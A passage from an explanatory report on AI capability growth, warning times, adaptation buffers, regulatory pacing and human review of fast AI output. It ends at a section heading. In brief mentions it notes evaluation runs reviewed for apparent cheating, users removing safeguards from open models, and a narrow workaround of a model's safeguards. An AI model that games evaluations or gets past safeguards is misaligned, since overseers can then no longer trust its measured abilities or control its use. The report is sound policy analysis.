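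Such laboratories ease the bottleneck of physical experiments. Suppose design takes a quarter of a project's time and making and testing take the rest. If AI made design instantaneous, the project would finish only a third faster. If robots also made the other steps ten times as fast, it would finish about 13 times as fast. Light-emitting crystals suit these laboratories well because they form in minutes and a sensor can read their colour at once. A new transistor, by contrast, may have to spend months in a factory before anyone can test it.

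Automated laboratories can also make mistakes quickly. In 2023 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their A-Lab had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Outside chemists re-examined the data and concluded that the software had misread the measurements used to identify the materials, and that probably none were new. The work also required human checking, which takes longer than 17 days.

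Nobody has a reliable figure for how much AI has sped up the field as a whole. A 2024 paper by an MIT doctoral student seemed to provide one, reporting that scientists at a large company discovered 44 per cent more materials with AI. In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the paper's data and asked for its withdrawal.

AI has also begun to help place atoms. In 2022 researchers in Finland trained a system that learned by trial and error to move silver atoms with a microscope tip, a task that normally needs an expert's constant attention. The system found good settings and kept working without supervision. However well it is operated, though, the microscope still moves only one atom at a time.

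## How much warning does exponential growth leave?

AI's time horizon, unlike molecular manufacturing, has a measured growth rate, and its doubling time converts directly into a warning time.

If a quantity starts at x₀ and doubles every d days, it is x₀ · 2^(t/d) after t days. It reaches a threshold X when 2^(t/d) = X/x₀. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives:

warning time = d × log₂(X/x₀)

The number of doublings needed to reach a threshold is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the threshold and the present level. Reaching a threshold a thousand times the present level takes about ten doublings, and reaching one a million times the present level takes only about twenty.

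In the formula, the time left doesn't depend on how long the growth has already lasted. People who first notice a problem when it reaches a tenth of the dangerous level have 3.3 doublings left. That is 14 months if the doubling time is 131 days, and about 3,000 years if it is 900 years, Hanson's estimate for the farming economy.

### From sixteen hours to a year

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. By November GPT-6 Astra's was about 40 hours, a full-time working week. The table shows how long the horizon would take to reach a working month (about 167 hours) and a working year (about 2,000 hours) at three doubling times: METR's figure for 2019–2025 (196 days), its figure for 2023 onwards (131 days), and the 3.6 months that Faisal reports from the November update.

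| Start | Threshold | Doublings | At 3.6 months | At 131 days | At 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | One work-month | 3.4 | 12 months | 15 months | 22 months |
| 16 hours | One work-year | 7.0 | 2.1 years | 2.5 years | 3.7 years |
| 40 hours | One work-month | 2.1 | 7 months | 9 months | 13 months |
| 40 hours | One work-year | 5.6 | 1.7 years | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |

If the time horizon doubles every 131 days, it would grow from 16 hours in April 2026 to a work-month in June 2027. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026 gives August 2027. The two dates are close, although METR used different sets of tasks for the two measurements.

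These examples illustrate the formula and are not forecasts. They assume that the trend continues and that long tasks keep getting harder for AI at the same rate as short ones. Nguyen and Fithian found that the second assumption was false even within the range METR had tested. A work-month here means a month of well-specified software work by someone new to the project, so an AI that can do that work can't necessarily replace an employee for a month.

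The amount of warning also depends on how much reliability a user needs. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was about three and a half doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. METR finds that the two grow at very similar rates, so if they double every 131 days, a user who needs 80% reliability would wait about 15 months longer than one who needs 50%.

### If the trend bends

A change in the doubling time matters most for distant thresholds, because reaching them takes more doublings. If every doubling from 16 hours takes 131 days, the work-month arrives after 15 months and the work-year after 2.5 years. If the first doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10 per cent longer than the one before, the work-month arrives after 16 months and the work-year after 3.4 years. If each later doubling is instead 10 per cent shorter, the work-month arrives after 13 months and the work-year after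 1.9 years.

There is a good argument for expecting a slowdown. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an online post about METR's January results, predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable fraction of compute spending. A company can increase this training tenfold without buying many more chips while it is a small part of the budget, but once it is a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. METR's November figures did not show the slowdown.

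Whitfill and colleagues modelled a slowdown in compute starting around 2028. It would now affect the month-long milestone less than they expected, because the horizon passes a month in 2027 at the table's two faster rates. The slowdown is more likely to affect the work-year milestone. At the 131-day rate, the horizon doesn't reach a work-year until about the end of 2028, even starting from 40 hours.

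Nobody has a well-established doubling time for work that a computer can't check. The speed-up Epoch AI measured was concentrated in mathematics and programming, so applying the fastest rates to management or scientific judgement would probably underestimate the time left to adapt.

### A wrong starting point and a wrong growth rate

An error in the current level shifts the warning time by a fixed amount, while an error in the doubling time multiplies it. If the true level is ten times lower than the measured one, the threshold is log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doublings further away. At the 131-day rate, that adds 14 months, however distant the threshold is. If the true doubling time is ten times longer than the measured one, the 2.5 years to reach a work-year becomes 25 years.

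Most of the errors METR's critics have found in the starting level are much smaller than tenfold. METR's March 2026 correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20 per cent, which delays reaching a threshold by up to about six weeks. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, which brings a threshold six to ten weeks closer. The largest error in that analysis, a factor of 2.3, moves the date by only about five months.

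METR's 95% interval for the 131-day doubling time is 107 to 161 days. A time horizon of 16 hours could therefore grow to a work-year in 2.0 to 3.1 years. That range reflects only the uncertainty in the doubling time and doesn't allow for any change in the trend.

The starting level matters more when the threshold is close. A work-month is only 3.4 doublings from 16 hours, so a tenfold error in the starting level could mean that AI has almost reached the threshold already, or that the threshold is twice as far away as it looked.

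Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the starting level is off by much more than tenfold for real work. Naam compares time horizons extrapolated from the ECI with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal research tasks. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Each gap is a little over five doublings, which would delay a threshold by nearly two years at one doubling every 131 days.

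If that were the only disagreement, Naam's critique would add two years of warning. But he also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, and slower growth would make every remaining doubling take longer. Four months is too short a period to establish this, since a horizon that doubles every 131 days would not have doubled even once. Naam also responds to the objection that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible, which has some force. If nobody could do more than a fifth of the tasks at any given length, no model could succeed on 80 per cent of them. The figures are still good evidence that METR's horizons overstate what AI can do in an ordinary research job.

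### The time it takes to find out

The formula counts from the moment a model reaches a given level, but most people learn about it later. An evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks. The test runs, about a thousand of them, could in principle finish in a day, but software breaks, some tasks need repairs, and several people have to review the runs that look like cheating.

Publication can add further delay. METR published a time horizon for o3 on the day OpenAI released it, but took 25 days after release to publish one for Claude Opus 4.5 and 11 weeks for Gemini 3 Pro. It skips some models. In May 2026, it listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 among those without a measurement.

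Companies also have their models some time before the public does. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before the model's release, recorded its observations on 23 September and published them on 9 November. With a doubling time of 131 days, the best time horizon grows by 28 per cent in those 47 days.

Then people have to recognise that the trend has changed, which can take longer than measuring any one model. Researchers suspected that progress had sped up soon after the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, but Epoch AI didn't publish its statistical comparison of different curves until April 2026, 19 months after the model appeared. At 131 days per doubling, the horizon grows about twentyfold in 19 months.

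Specialists can react faster. On 14 January, Cotra published a forecast for the end of 2026, then called it much too conservative on 5 March, a month after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. But Cotra follows these results for a living, unlike most of the officials and managers who would have to act.

A test can also become too easy to measure the best models. METR released its enlarged set of tasks at the end of January 2026, and in its February progress report it already described the set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost everything in it. By 8 May METR was warning that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it didn't publish results from longer tasks until 20 November. For more than six months, the public could tell that the best models' horizons were above 16 hours but not how far above. If horizons double every 131 days, that is enough time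 for one and a half doublings.

This problem will get worse if horizons keep growing. In the title of their November update, Kinniment and colleagues describe AI's abilities as "getting harder to measure". Timing a person on a month-long task takes at least a month. A single attempt at a year-long task takes a year, during which the horizon of the best models would double almost three times. METR can ask experts to estimate how long such tasks would take, as it did for most of the longest tasks in its January set, but estimates are less reliable than timings.

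These delays shorten the warning time. Suppose people hear about the 16-hour model seven weeks late and then wait six months to be sure that the trend is continuing. They will have used up more than half of the 15 months before AI reaches a work-month. Most legislatures need longer than the remaining seven months to pass a law.

### Why the effects may take longer

A new ability in the laboratory changes little until people use it, and that takes time too. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, even if the technology improves quickly. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products that companies build with those methods, and diffusion, which is the spread of those products through society. Diffusion can go only as fast as people learn new habits and organisations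 change how they work.

Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned the whole factory, which took decades. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution to slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that many American hospitals had installed. It did well in its developer's tests, but outside researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases.

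The number of users looks like evidence against them. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in late 2023, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in September 2026, according to OpenAI. Google's Gemini app has more than a billion monthly users. These apps reached so many people faster than almost any other technology, mainly because their users already had phones and internet connections.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that trying AI is very different from relying on it. They cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. Growth in ChatGPT's users has also slowed. Between late 2023 and October 2025, its weekly users doubled in less than eight months on average. At the pace of the year that followed, doubling would take about 19 months.

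Programming is a better test, because programmers adopted AI early and their output is easy to count. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to a September 2026 MIT Sloan article. Downloads didn't rise to match. Writing code got much faster, but people still had to decide what to build, test it, and persuade someone to use it.

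A simple calculation shows how tight that limit could be. Suppose coding became 2.8 times as fast (a 180 per cent increase), everything else took as long as before, and releases rose by 30 per cent as a result. Coding must then have been about 36 per cent of the work behind a release. Even if AI wrote code instantly, releases would rise by only 56 per cent in total until the other steps sped up too. Coding's true share could be higher, because 180 per cent is the top of the researchers' range, but a much smaller rise in releases than in coding speed is what one would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

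Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker where AI can take over the other steps as well. *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* accepts that regulation, worries about jobs and bottlenecks will hold AI back, but only "for a while". It argues that people who lose work to a machine have always moved to jobs that no machine could do, but that AI may eventually learn those jobs faster than people can retrain. In its imagined example, robots build a whole industry on an asteroid, where nobody needs a permit and no existing organisation has to change. But that story begins in 2055, and the essay calls predictions of massive change in the next few years unrealistic. Even if the essay is right, then, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument could hold for a few decades.

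AI research is a more immediate exception. The companies that build the models are also their keenest users, and they don't have to wait for hospitals or banks to adopt them. Slow diffusion can therefore give the rest of society more time to adapt to AI at work, but it does little to slow the feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI.

Slow diffusion also creates safety risks. A criminal group can start using a new model the day it becomes available, while a hospital may need a year to approve software that would protect it. The risk of misuse depends on when the first few dangerous people get the ability.

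### Adaptation buffers

In a 2025 essay on AI misuse, Helen Toner, who studies AI policy and formerly sat on OpenAI's board, calls the time between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced AI models and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". At first only a few companies can afford to train a model with the capability. Better methods then cut the cost every year, until so many developers can do it that no government could stop them all. Toner argues that trying to prevent this spread permanently would fail and require very intrusive controls. She thinks society should instead use the buffer to prepare, for example by fixing vulnerable software or getting better at detecting disease outbreaks.

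The fall in the compute needed for a given ability gives a rough upper limit on the buffer. Suppose a developer has a hundredth of the computing power that the first company used. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, Anson Ho's best guess, the smaller developer catches up in two years. Catching up takes 6.6 years at the low end of Ho's range, twofold a year, and 14 months at the high end, fiftyfold a year. Buying more chips would shorten all of these times.

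Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, usually end the buffer sooner. Their developers can't withdraw them after release, and users can remove their safeguards. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025 it put the average gap at three months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models, which include most of the strongest open ones, had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

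Those estimates predate most of the progress of 2026, but a gap of three to seven months is a reasonable working figure. The true gap for a particular dangerous skill could be longer, because developers often tune open models to do well on popular tests. It could also disappear if someone steals a frontier model's weights or gets past the safeguards on the company's own service.

Faster progress shortens the buffer even if open models don't get any closer to the frontier in ability. Suppose the best open model always has a quarter of the leading model's time horizon, which puts it two doublings behind. That gap was 13 months when the horizon doubled every 196 days, and it is about seven months at 3.6 months per doubling.

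### A worked example

Consider a cyberattack that would take an expert one work-month, against a network whose staff watch for intruders and try to stop them. AI can already carry out many shorter or easier attacks. Suppose its time horizon for such attacks matches its horizon for software in general, about 40 hours in November 2026, and doubles every 131 days. Suppose also that open models follow three to seven months later, and that organisations need a year to strengthen their networks.

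| Event | Months after November 2026 |
|---|---|
| A frontier model succeeds at half of such attacks | 9 |
| The public learns of it, after a seven-week delay | 10.5 |
| An open model can do the same | 12 to 16 |
| Defences are ready, if work starts in November 2026 | 12 |
| Defences are ready, if work starts when the public learns | 22.5 |

Organisations that start at once finish preparing just before or well before the open model appears. Those that wait for a published measurement are exposed for six and a half to ten and a half months. If the horizon doubles every 196 days instead, everyone gets about four more months before the frontier model appears, but the late starters are exposed for just as long, because their exposure depends on the buffer, the reporting delay and the time they need to prepare, not on when the frontier model appears.

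A success rate of one half may also be too high a threshold for this purpose. An attacker who can try ten targets may be satisfied with a success rate of one in ten. On the curve METR fitted for Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon at a 10 per cent success rate is roughly 40 times as long as at 50 per cent, a difference of more than five doublings. That estimate extrapolates far beyond the tasks METR had tested, and repeated attempts help less when a model always fails at the same kinds of task. Even so, attackers who accept a lower success rate would reach their threshold before the date in the table.

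Companies can lengthen the buffer by giving defenders access first. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but offered it only to selected companies and organisations that maintain widely used software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. This works only if the repairs reach the people who need them. In March 2017 Microsoft released a free patch for a flaw in Windows, but many organisations had not installed it about two months later, when the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disrupt around a third of England's National Health Service trusts.

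## Can laws and public institutions keep pace?

A well-run organisation can install a software patch within days, but a new law usually takes years. Legal scholars call this mismatch the pacing problem. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant (2011) argues that technology keeps accelerating while the law, if anything, slows down, because legislatures are gridlocked, regulations are rigid and courts are slow. Some problems then fall under outdated rules, and others escape meaningful oversight. The business and technology writer Larry Downes wrote in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) that technology changes exponentially, but social, economic and legal systems change incrementally.

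Downes's rule oversimplifies how both technology and government change. Chip density no longer grows at its old rate, and governments sometimes act within hours. Laws also fall behind for several reasons, and faster technology makes only some of them worse.

### Why laws fall behind

Slow procedures are a bigger problem when technology advances faster. The European Union (EU) took 39 months to turn its proposed AI Act into law. A technology that doubles every two years, as in Moore's law, grows about threefold in that time. The training compute of frontier models, which doubles every 5.2 months, grows about 200-fold.

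Officials' lack of technical knowledge also gets worse, because what they learn goes out of date sooner. David Collingridge described a related difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that it is hard to change. If a technology spreads quickly, officials may have very little time when they know enough to act and can still change it easily.

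Some delay in regulation is deliberate, as it was with the bans on white phosphorus matches, and has little to do with the speed of the technology. But speed does increase the reward for stalling. A company that can triple its sales in a year gains a lot from a year without rules, and ends that year with three times as many customers who might object to a ban.

Disagreement about aims depends least on how fast technology changes. People who disagree about whether the police should scan faces in a crowd would still disagree if cameras never improved. Better procedures and better-informed officials can't settle such a dispute, so they won't end a legislative deadlock that it causes.

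### The EU AI Act

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and imposes duties on "high-risk" ones, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. The table shows its main dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2023 | Parliament and member governments agree on the main points |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
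| February 2025 | The first bans apply |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes postponing the high-risk duties |
| July 2026 | The amending law, the Digital Omnibus, enters into force |
| August 2026 | Original date for most high-risk duties |
| December 2027 | New date for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending |
| August 2028 | New date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

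In the preamble to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), lawmakers attributed the postponement to delays in the technical standards that companies needed, the national authorities and the inspection arrangements. These are problems of procedure and expertise. But companies had also lobbied for more time. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause.

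The amendment took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, roughly a fifth of the time the original Act needed. It took effect six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. The EU can evidently legislate quickly when the proposal is narrow and a deadline is close, but in this case it mainly postponed its own rules.

About 80 months separate the April 2021 proposal from the first high-risk duties in December 2027. If training compute kept doubling every 5.2 months throughout, it would double about 15 times and grow roughly 40,000-fold. Under the original timetable it would have grown about 5,000-fold, so the 16-month postponement multiplies the growth by about eight.

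The Act's high-risk duties depend on what people use AI for, not on the size of the model, so the Act doesn't go out of date as fast as training compute grows. An employer who uses AI to turn down job applicants must keep records and assign a competent person to oversee it, whether the model took 10²³ operations to train or 10²⁷. Compute is also not the same as ability, and shortages of money or chips may break the growth trend before the end of 2027.

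The calculation matters more for specific details the drafters wrote in 2021, such as a number or a list of techniques, because these have to remain sensible through 15 doublings. The Commission's proposal also omitted separate duties for general-purpose models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. Legislators added a chapter on these models during the negotiations, and it took effect 28 months before the high-risk duties at the centre of the original plan.

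Postponing the high-risk duties also has a lasting effect, because systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Each month of delay therefore increases the number of exempt systems, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Developers update AI products so often that many will lose the exemption, but the exemption gives companies a reason to keep old systems running.

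### Thirteen years and five hours

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without further human intervention. In 2013, governments agreed to discuss them under a UN convention on inhumane weapons. On 21 November 2026, they agreed to start developing rules. Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames opposition from the United States and Russia.

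The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. Yet in 1995 its members banned lasers designed to blind people, less than two years after experts began preparatory meetings. Armies could easily do without blinding lasers, but several of the strongest military powers expect autonomous weapons to be very useful. Disagreement about aims has been the main obstacle to an agreement on autonomous weapons, and slower progress in AI would probably not have removed it.

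Governments that want a treaty quickly can negotiate it without the countries that object. In October 1996 Canada invited other countries to negotiate a ban on anti-personnel landmines outside the UN convention, and 14 months later more than 120 of them signed it. The United States, Russia and China still haven't joined.

At the other extreme, a US government order took two AI models off the market worldwide in less than five hours. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026. It required the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. In a blog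 post with the same title as Anthropic's statement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) published the log of a script that had been sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, with replies stopping at 9:59 pm.

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it needs a licence for a certain kind of export. It sends such letters fairly regularly to firms that sell chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national anywhere in the world.

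The letter may not have been lawful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department used a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, such as Russia and China, to restrict people from every country. The rules do treat showing controlled source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But people who use Fable 5 send questions and get answers without ever seeing its code or its weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

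The government could reply that a rival can use enough of those answers to train its own model, a method called distillation. The essay's best counterargument is that the same rules exempt object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make object code a controlled export, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chatbot's answers one. A lawsuit filed on 23 June makes a similar case against the order.

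The facts were also in dispute. Anthropic believed the order rested on a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. It said other public models could find the same flaws. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told a congressional committee in July that the government had assessed the risk itself. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the decision and were not required to. Without a published assessment, outsiders can't tell who was right.

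The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return the next day. Even so, the order has had a lasting influence. Two weeks after it was issued, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it widely only after the administration agreed. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate. Yet an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models.

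| Action | Time taken | Who had to agree |
|---|---|---|
| UN autonomous weapons: first decision to hold talks to decision to develop rules | 13 years | Every government in the convention |
| EU AI Act: proposal to entry into force | 39 months | European Parliament and a large majority of member governments |
| EU Digital Omnibus: proposal to entry into force | 8 months | The same |
| US order on Anthropic's models: letter to shutdown | Under 5 hours | One government department |

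The actions differ so much that their times can be compared only roughly, but the number of parties who could block each action explains more of the difference in times than the speed of the technology does. Those parties also catch mistakes. In the Anthropic case, nobody outside the government could question the evidence or the legal basis until hundreds of millions of people had lost access.

### Nanomaterials

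Regulators have had much more time to respond to nanotechnology than to AI. Drexler warned about self-copying machines as early as 1986, and Joy did so in 2000. By 2003 ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, wanted a moratorium on manufactured nanomaterials. Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the field in 2004. They found no evidence that self-copying machines were possible, but they were concerned about ordinary nanoparticles and recommended regulating them as new substances under chemicals law.

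A familiar material can behave differently as nanoparticles because it has much more surface for the same volume. A solid cube one centimetre wide has a surface area of 6 square centimetres. Cut into cubes 10 nanometres wide, the same material has a surface area of 600 square metres and can make far more contact with lungs or cells.

The EU's main chemicals law, REACH, began to apply in 2007 without any specific rules for nanomaterials. The EU needed a definition of nanomaterials before writing such rules. The European Commission adopted one in 2011 in response to increased public concern, according to its *Review of the Commission Recommendation 2011/696/EU on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022). The Commission was supposed to review the definition by 2014, according to Verisk 3E, a company that advises on chemical rules, but the review ran from 2013 to 2021, and the new definition came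 out in June 2022.

Under both versions, a material qualifies as a nanomaterial if at least half of its particles, by number, measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in at least one direction. A powder in which half the particles are 50 nanometres wide and half are 500 is a nanomaterial, even though the small particles make up only a thousandth of its weight. If their share of the particles fell to 49 per cent, the powder would no longer qualify. To apply the rule, a laboratory has to count and measure particles that are too small for an ordinary microscope and often stick together in clumps.

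The current definition also excludes any material with less than 6 square metres of surface per cubic centimetre. Cubes one micrometre wide have that much, so this rules out mostly coarse powders without anyone counting their particles.

Chemicals law changed before the definition of nanomaterials did. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Public Health, since 1 January 2020 companies that make or import at least one tonne a year of a substance in nanoform have had to give specific information about that form when they register it. That was 16 years after the British academies' report. The definition is still disputed. In May 2023 the French health and safety agency ANSES (2023) called the new one too restrictive and warned that it could weaken protection of health and the environment. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) lists EU laws on pesticides, animal feed and food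 packaging that still don't define nanomaterials.

For molecular manufacturing, regulators had enough time because the technology moved more slowly than people had predicted. Nobody built an assembler, so the lack of a law on assemblers did no harm.

The rules for ordinary nanomaterials came late, even though the pace was clearly slower than in AI. Sunscreens with nanoparticles were on sale before 2004. The yearly number of research papers doubled about every 5.8 years, so there were fewer than three doublings in the 16 years from the academies' report to the registration duty, compared with 15 for AI training compute in the 80 months of the AI Act. Papers are a crude measure of how fast the risks were growing. Officials spent much of the 16 years working out how to measure the particles and where to set the cutoff.

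Nanomaterials have not caused a known health disaster on the scale of asbestos. This may be because most of them are fairly safe, or because other laws already covered some of the risk. For example, the EU has required cosmetics companies to label nanomaterials since 2013. In 2022 it used ordinary food law to ban the food colouring titanium dioxide, a powder that contains some nanoparticles, after its food safety agency could no longer rule out that the powder damages DNA. But it may be too early to know. A 2008 experiment found that long carbon nanotubes caused asbestos-like inflammation in mice, and asbestos usually takes decades to make people ill.

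Regulators could extend general laws that already existed. REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, already required companies to show how their chemicals could be used safely, so the EU could add rules for nanoforms by amending its annexes. Laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety can likewise cover some uses of AI without a perfect definition of AI.

### Rules designed for speed

Lawmakers can write rules that adjust without a new law each time, for example by setting thresholds that trigger duties automatically. Under the EU's REACH regulation, a company must supply the required information about a nanomaterial once its production reaches one tonne a year, so no official has to notice the growth and propose a rule.

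The AI Act has a similar threshold for general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations could pose a "systemic risk", and its developer has to test for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents. But compute is a less stable measure of danger than weight, because 10²⁵ operations can produce a more capable model every year, while a tonne of silver nanoparticles is as hazardous now as it was in 2020. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls tenfold a year, as Anson Ho estimates, a model trained just under the threshold can match one trained the year before with almost ten times as much compute. The largest models also pass ten times the threshold within about 17 months of first reaching it, so the rule begins to cover models that are no longer near the frontier.

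The AI Act deals with this by letting the Commission change the threshold itself. A change takes effect unless Parliament or the member governments object within three months, which either can extend to six. At fivefold growth a year, frontier training compute grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in that time. The Commission also needs time to draft the change, but compute still grows far less than the 200-fold it would in 39 months.

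Lawmakers delegate the details further, through technical standards written by specialists outside government. A company that follows an approved "harmonised standard" is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. The first major one for the AI Act covers quality management, meaning how a company organises its testing, records and responsibilities. CEN and CENELEC, the private European bodies that write such standards, adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert.

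To publish the standard that quickly, CEN and CENELEC skipped a formal vote. Normally their national members comment on a draft and later vote on the final text. Under the faster procedure, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two bodies can skip that vote if the first round goes well and address the comments in the next version. Someone who spots a problem may therefore have to wait until then for a fix. The two bodies call this exceptional and temporary. Even with the shortcut, the standard came out more than two months after companies were originally supposed to comply.

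Delegation raises a question of legitimacy even when no required vote is skipped. Voters can remove a member of parliament, but few of them know who sits on a standards committee, and large companies can afford to send more experts than charities or small firms can. This matters little when a committee is choosing the format of a test report, but a good deal when it has to decide how much bias in a hiring system is acceptable, because people who disagree about that disagree about aims, even if the question is put in technical terms.

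Expiry clauses let lawmakers act quickly without making a hasty rule permanent. In March 2021 the European Commission proposed a Covid certificate for travellers within the EU, and it was in use by July. The EU can therefore pass a law in under four months when most governments want the same thing. The law was due to lapse after a year, and legislators renewed it once before letting it end in June 2023. But a useful protection can also lapse just because legislators can't agree to renew it.

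Review clauses are weaker, since officials only have to reconsider a rule. The AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether the list of banned uses needs changing. In 2026 legislators banned apps that produce realistic nude images of real people without their consent, and AI that generates child sexual abuse material. The new bans applied from 2 December 2026, less than two and a half years after the Act entered into force. The review of the nanomaterial definition produced a new text more than seven years late, and no one faced consequences for the delay.

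The Commission's power to adjust the AI Act's threshold lasts five years and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the member governments object. Either can also revoke it at any time. Automatic renewal prevents the power from lapsing by accident, but it also lets the power continue when nobody is paying attention.

### What speed costs

Critics of the order against Anthropic object mainly that the government had no public standard. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because it followed neither a formal testing process nor an agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that an administration with this power could secretly give its own party early access to a new model before an election, or hold back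 a company whose competitor the president's family had invested in. These cases are hypothetical, and the Center is left-leaning and opposes this administration. But the objection would apply to any government, since nobody can check a secret decision for favouritism.

Companies also need to know what the rules will be. A firm that builds its product on a model can't plan for an order that removes the model in an evening. Slow lawmaking can be just as unpredictable. The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, and their postponement was confirmed in law only days before. Some companies had already spent money preparing, while those that hadn't prepared lost nothing.

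Aviation shows that a government can act fast without improvising. On 13 March 2019, three days after the second fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the US aviation regulator used an existing legal power to ground the aircraft, and it published the order. It let the planes fly again 20 months later, after Boeing had made changes that the regulator also published. Congress had done the slower work decades earlier, when it decided who could ground an aircraft and for what reasons.

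Anthropic and the Center for American Progress both want something similar for AI. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. The Center would let the president restrict a model temporarily, with disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Either approach would deal with slow procedure better than a new law for each danger or a secret letter.

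An AI regulator would have a harder job than the aviation regulator that grounded the 737 MAX, because it would often have to act on test results before any accident had happened. Those tests need to be good and open to challenge. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, praises the June executive order for setting up a government benchmark to measure when a model has become dangerous. But Conner (2026) reported in *The Many Open Questions* that, as of October, the administration had still not published the framework for reviewing models, so the public couldn't tell which ones it covered.

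## Can people still supervise work that AI does faster than they can check it?

Many rules on AI, including the EU AI Act's duties for employers, depend on a person supervising it. Supervision can become impossible when a system acts before anyone can react, as automated share trading sometimes does, or produces more work than anyone has time to check. Programmers and scientists already face the second problem, which several studies measured in 2026.

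### What happens when output doubles

Suppose a team makes 100 changes to its software each week, and its reviewers have time to read 80 of them. If AI doubles the team's output but the reviewers get no extra time, they can still read only 80 of the 200 changes. The share they review halves from 80 to 40 per cent, and the number of unread changes grows sixfold, from 20 to 120.

More generally, if output doubles every d years and reviewing capacity doubles every c years, the share reviewed after t years is

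s = s₀ · 2^(t/c − t/d)

where s₀ is the share at the start. If output doubles every year and capacity every two years, the share halves every two years. Hiring more reviewers only postpones the problem unless their number grows as fast as the output.

The formula assumes that people spend the same time on each change, but a team can also read faster or let AI do some of the reviewing. If the team instead holds every change until someone has read it properly, people stay in control, but the team completes only 80 changes a week, however fast AI writes them.

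### A company that doubled its output

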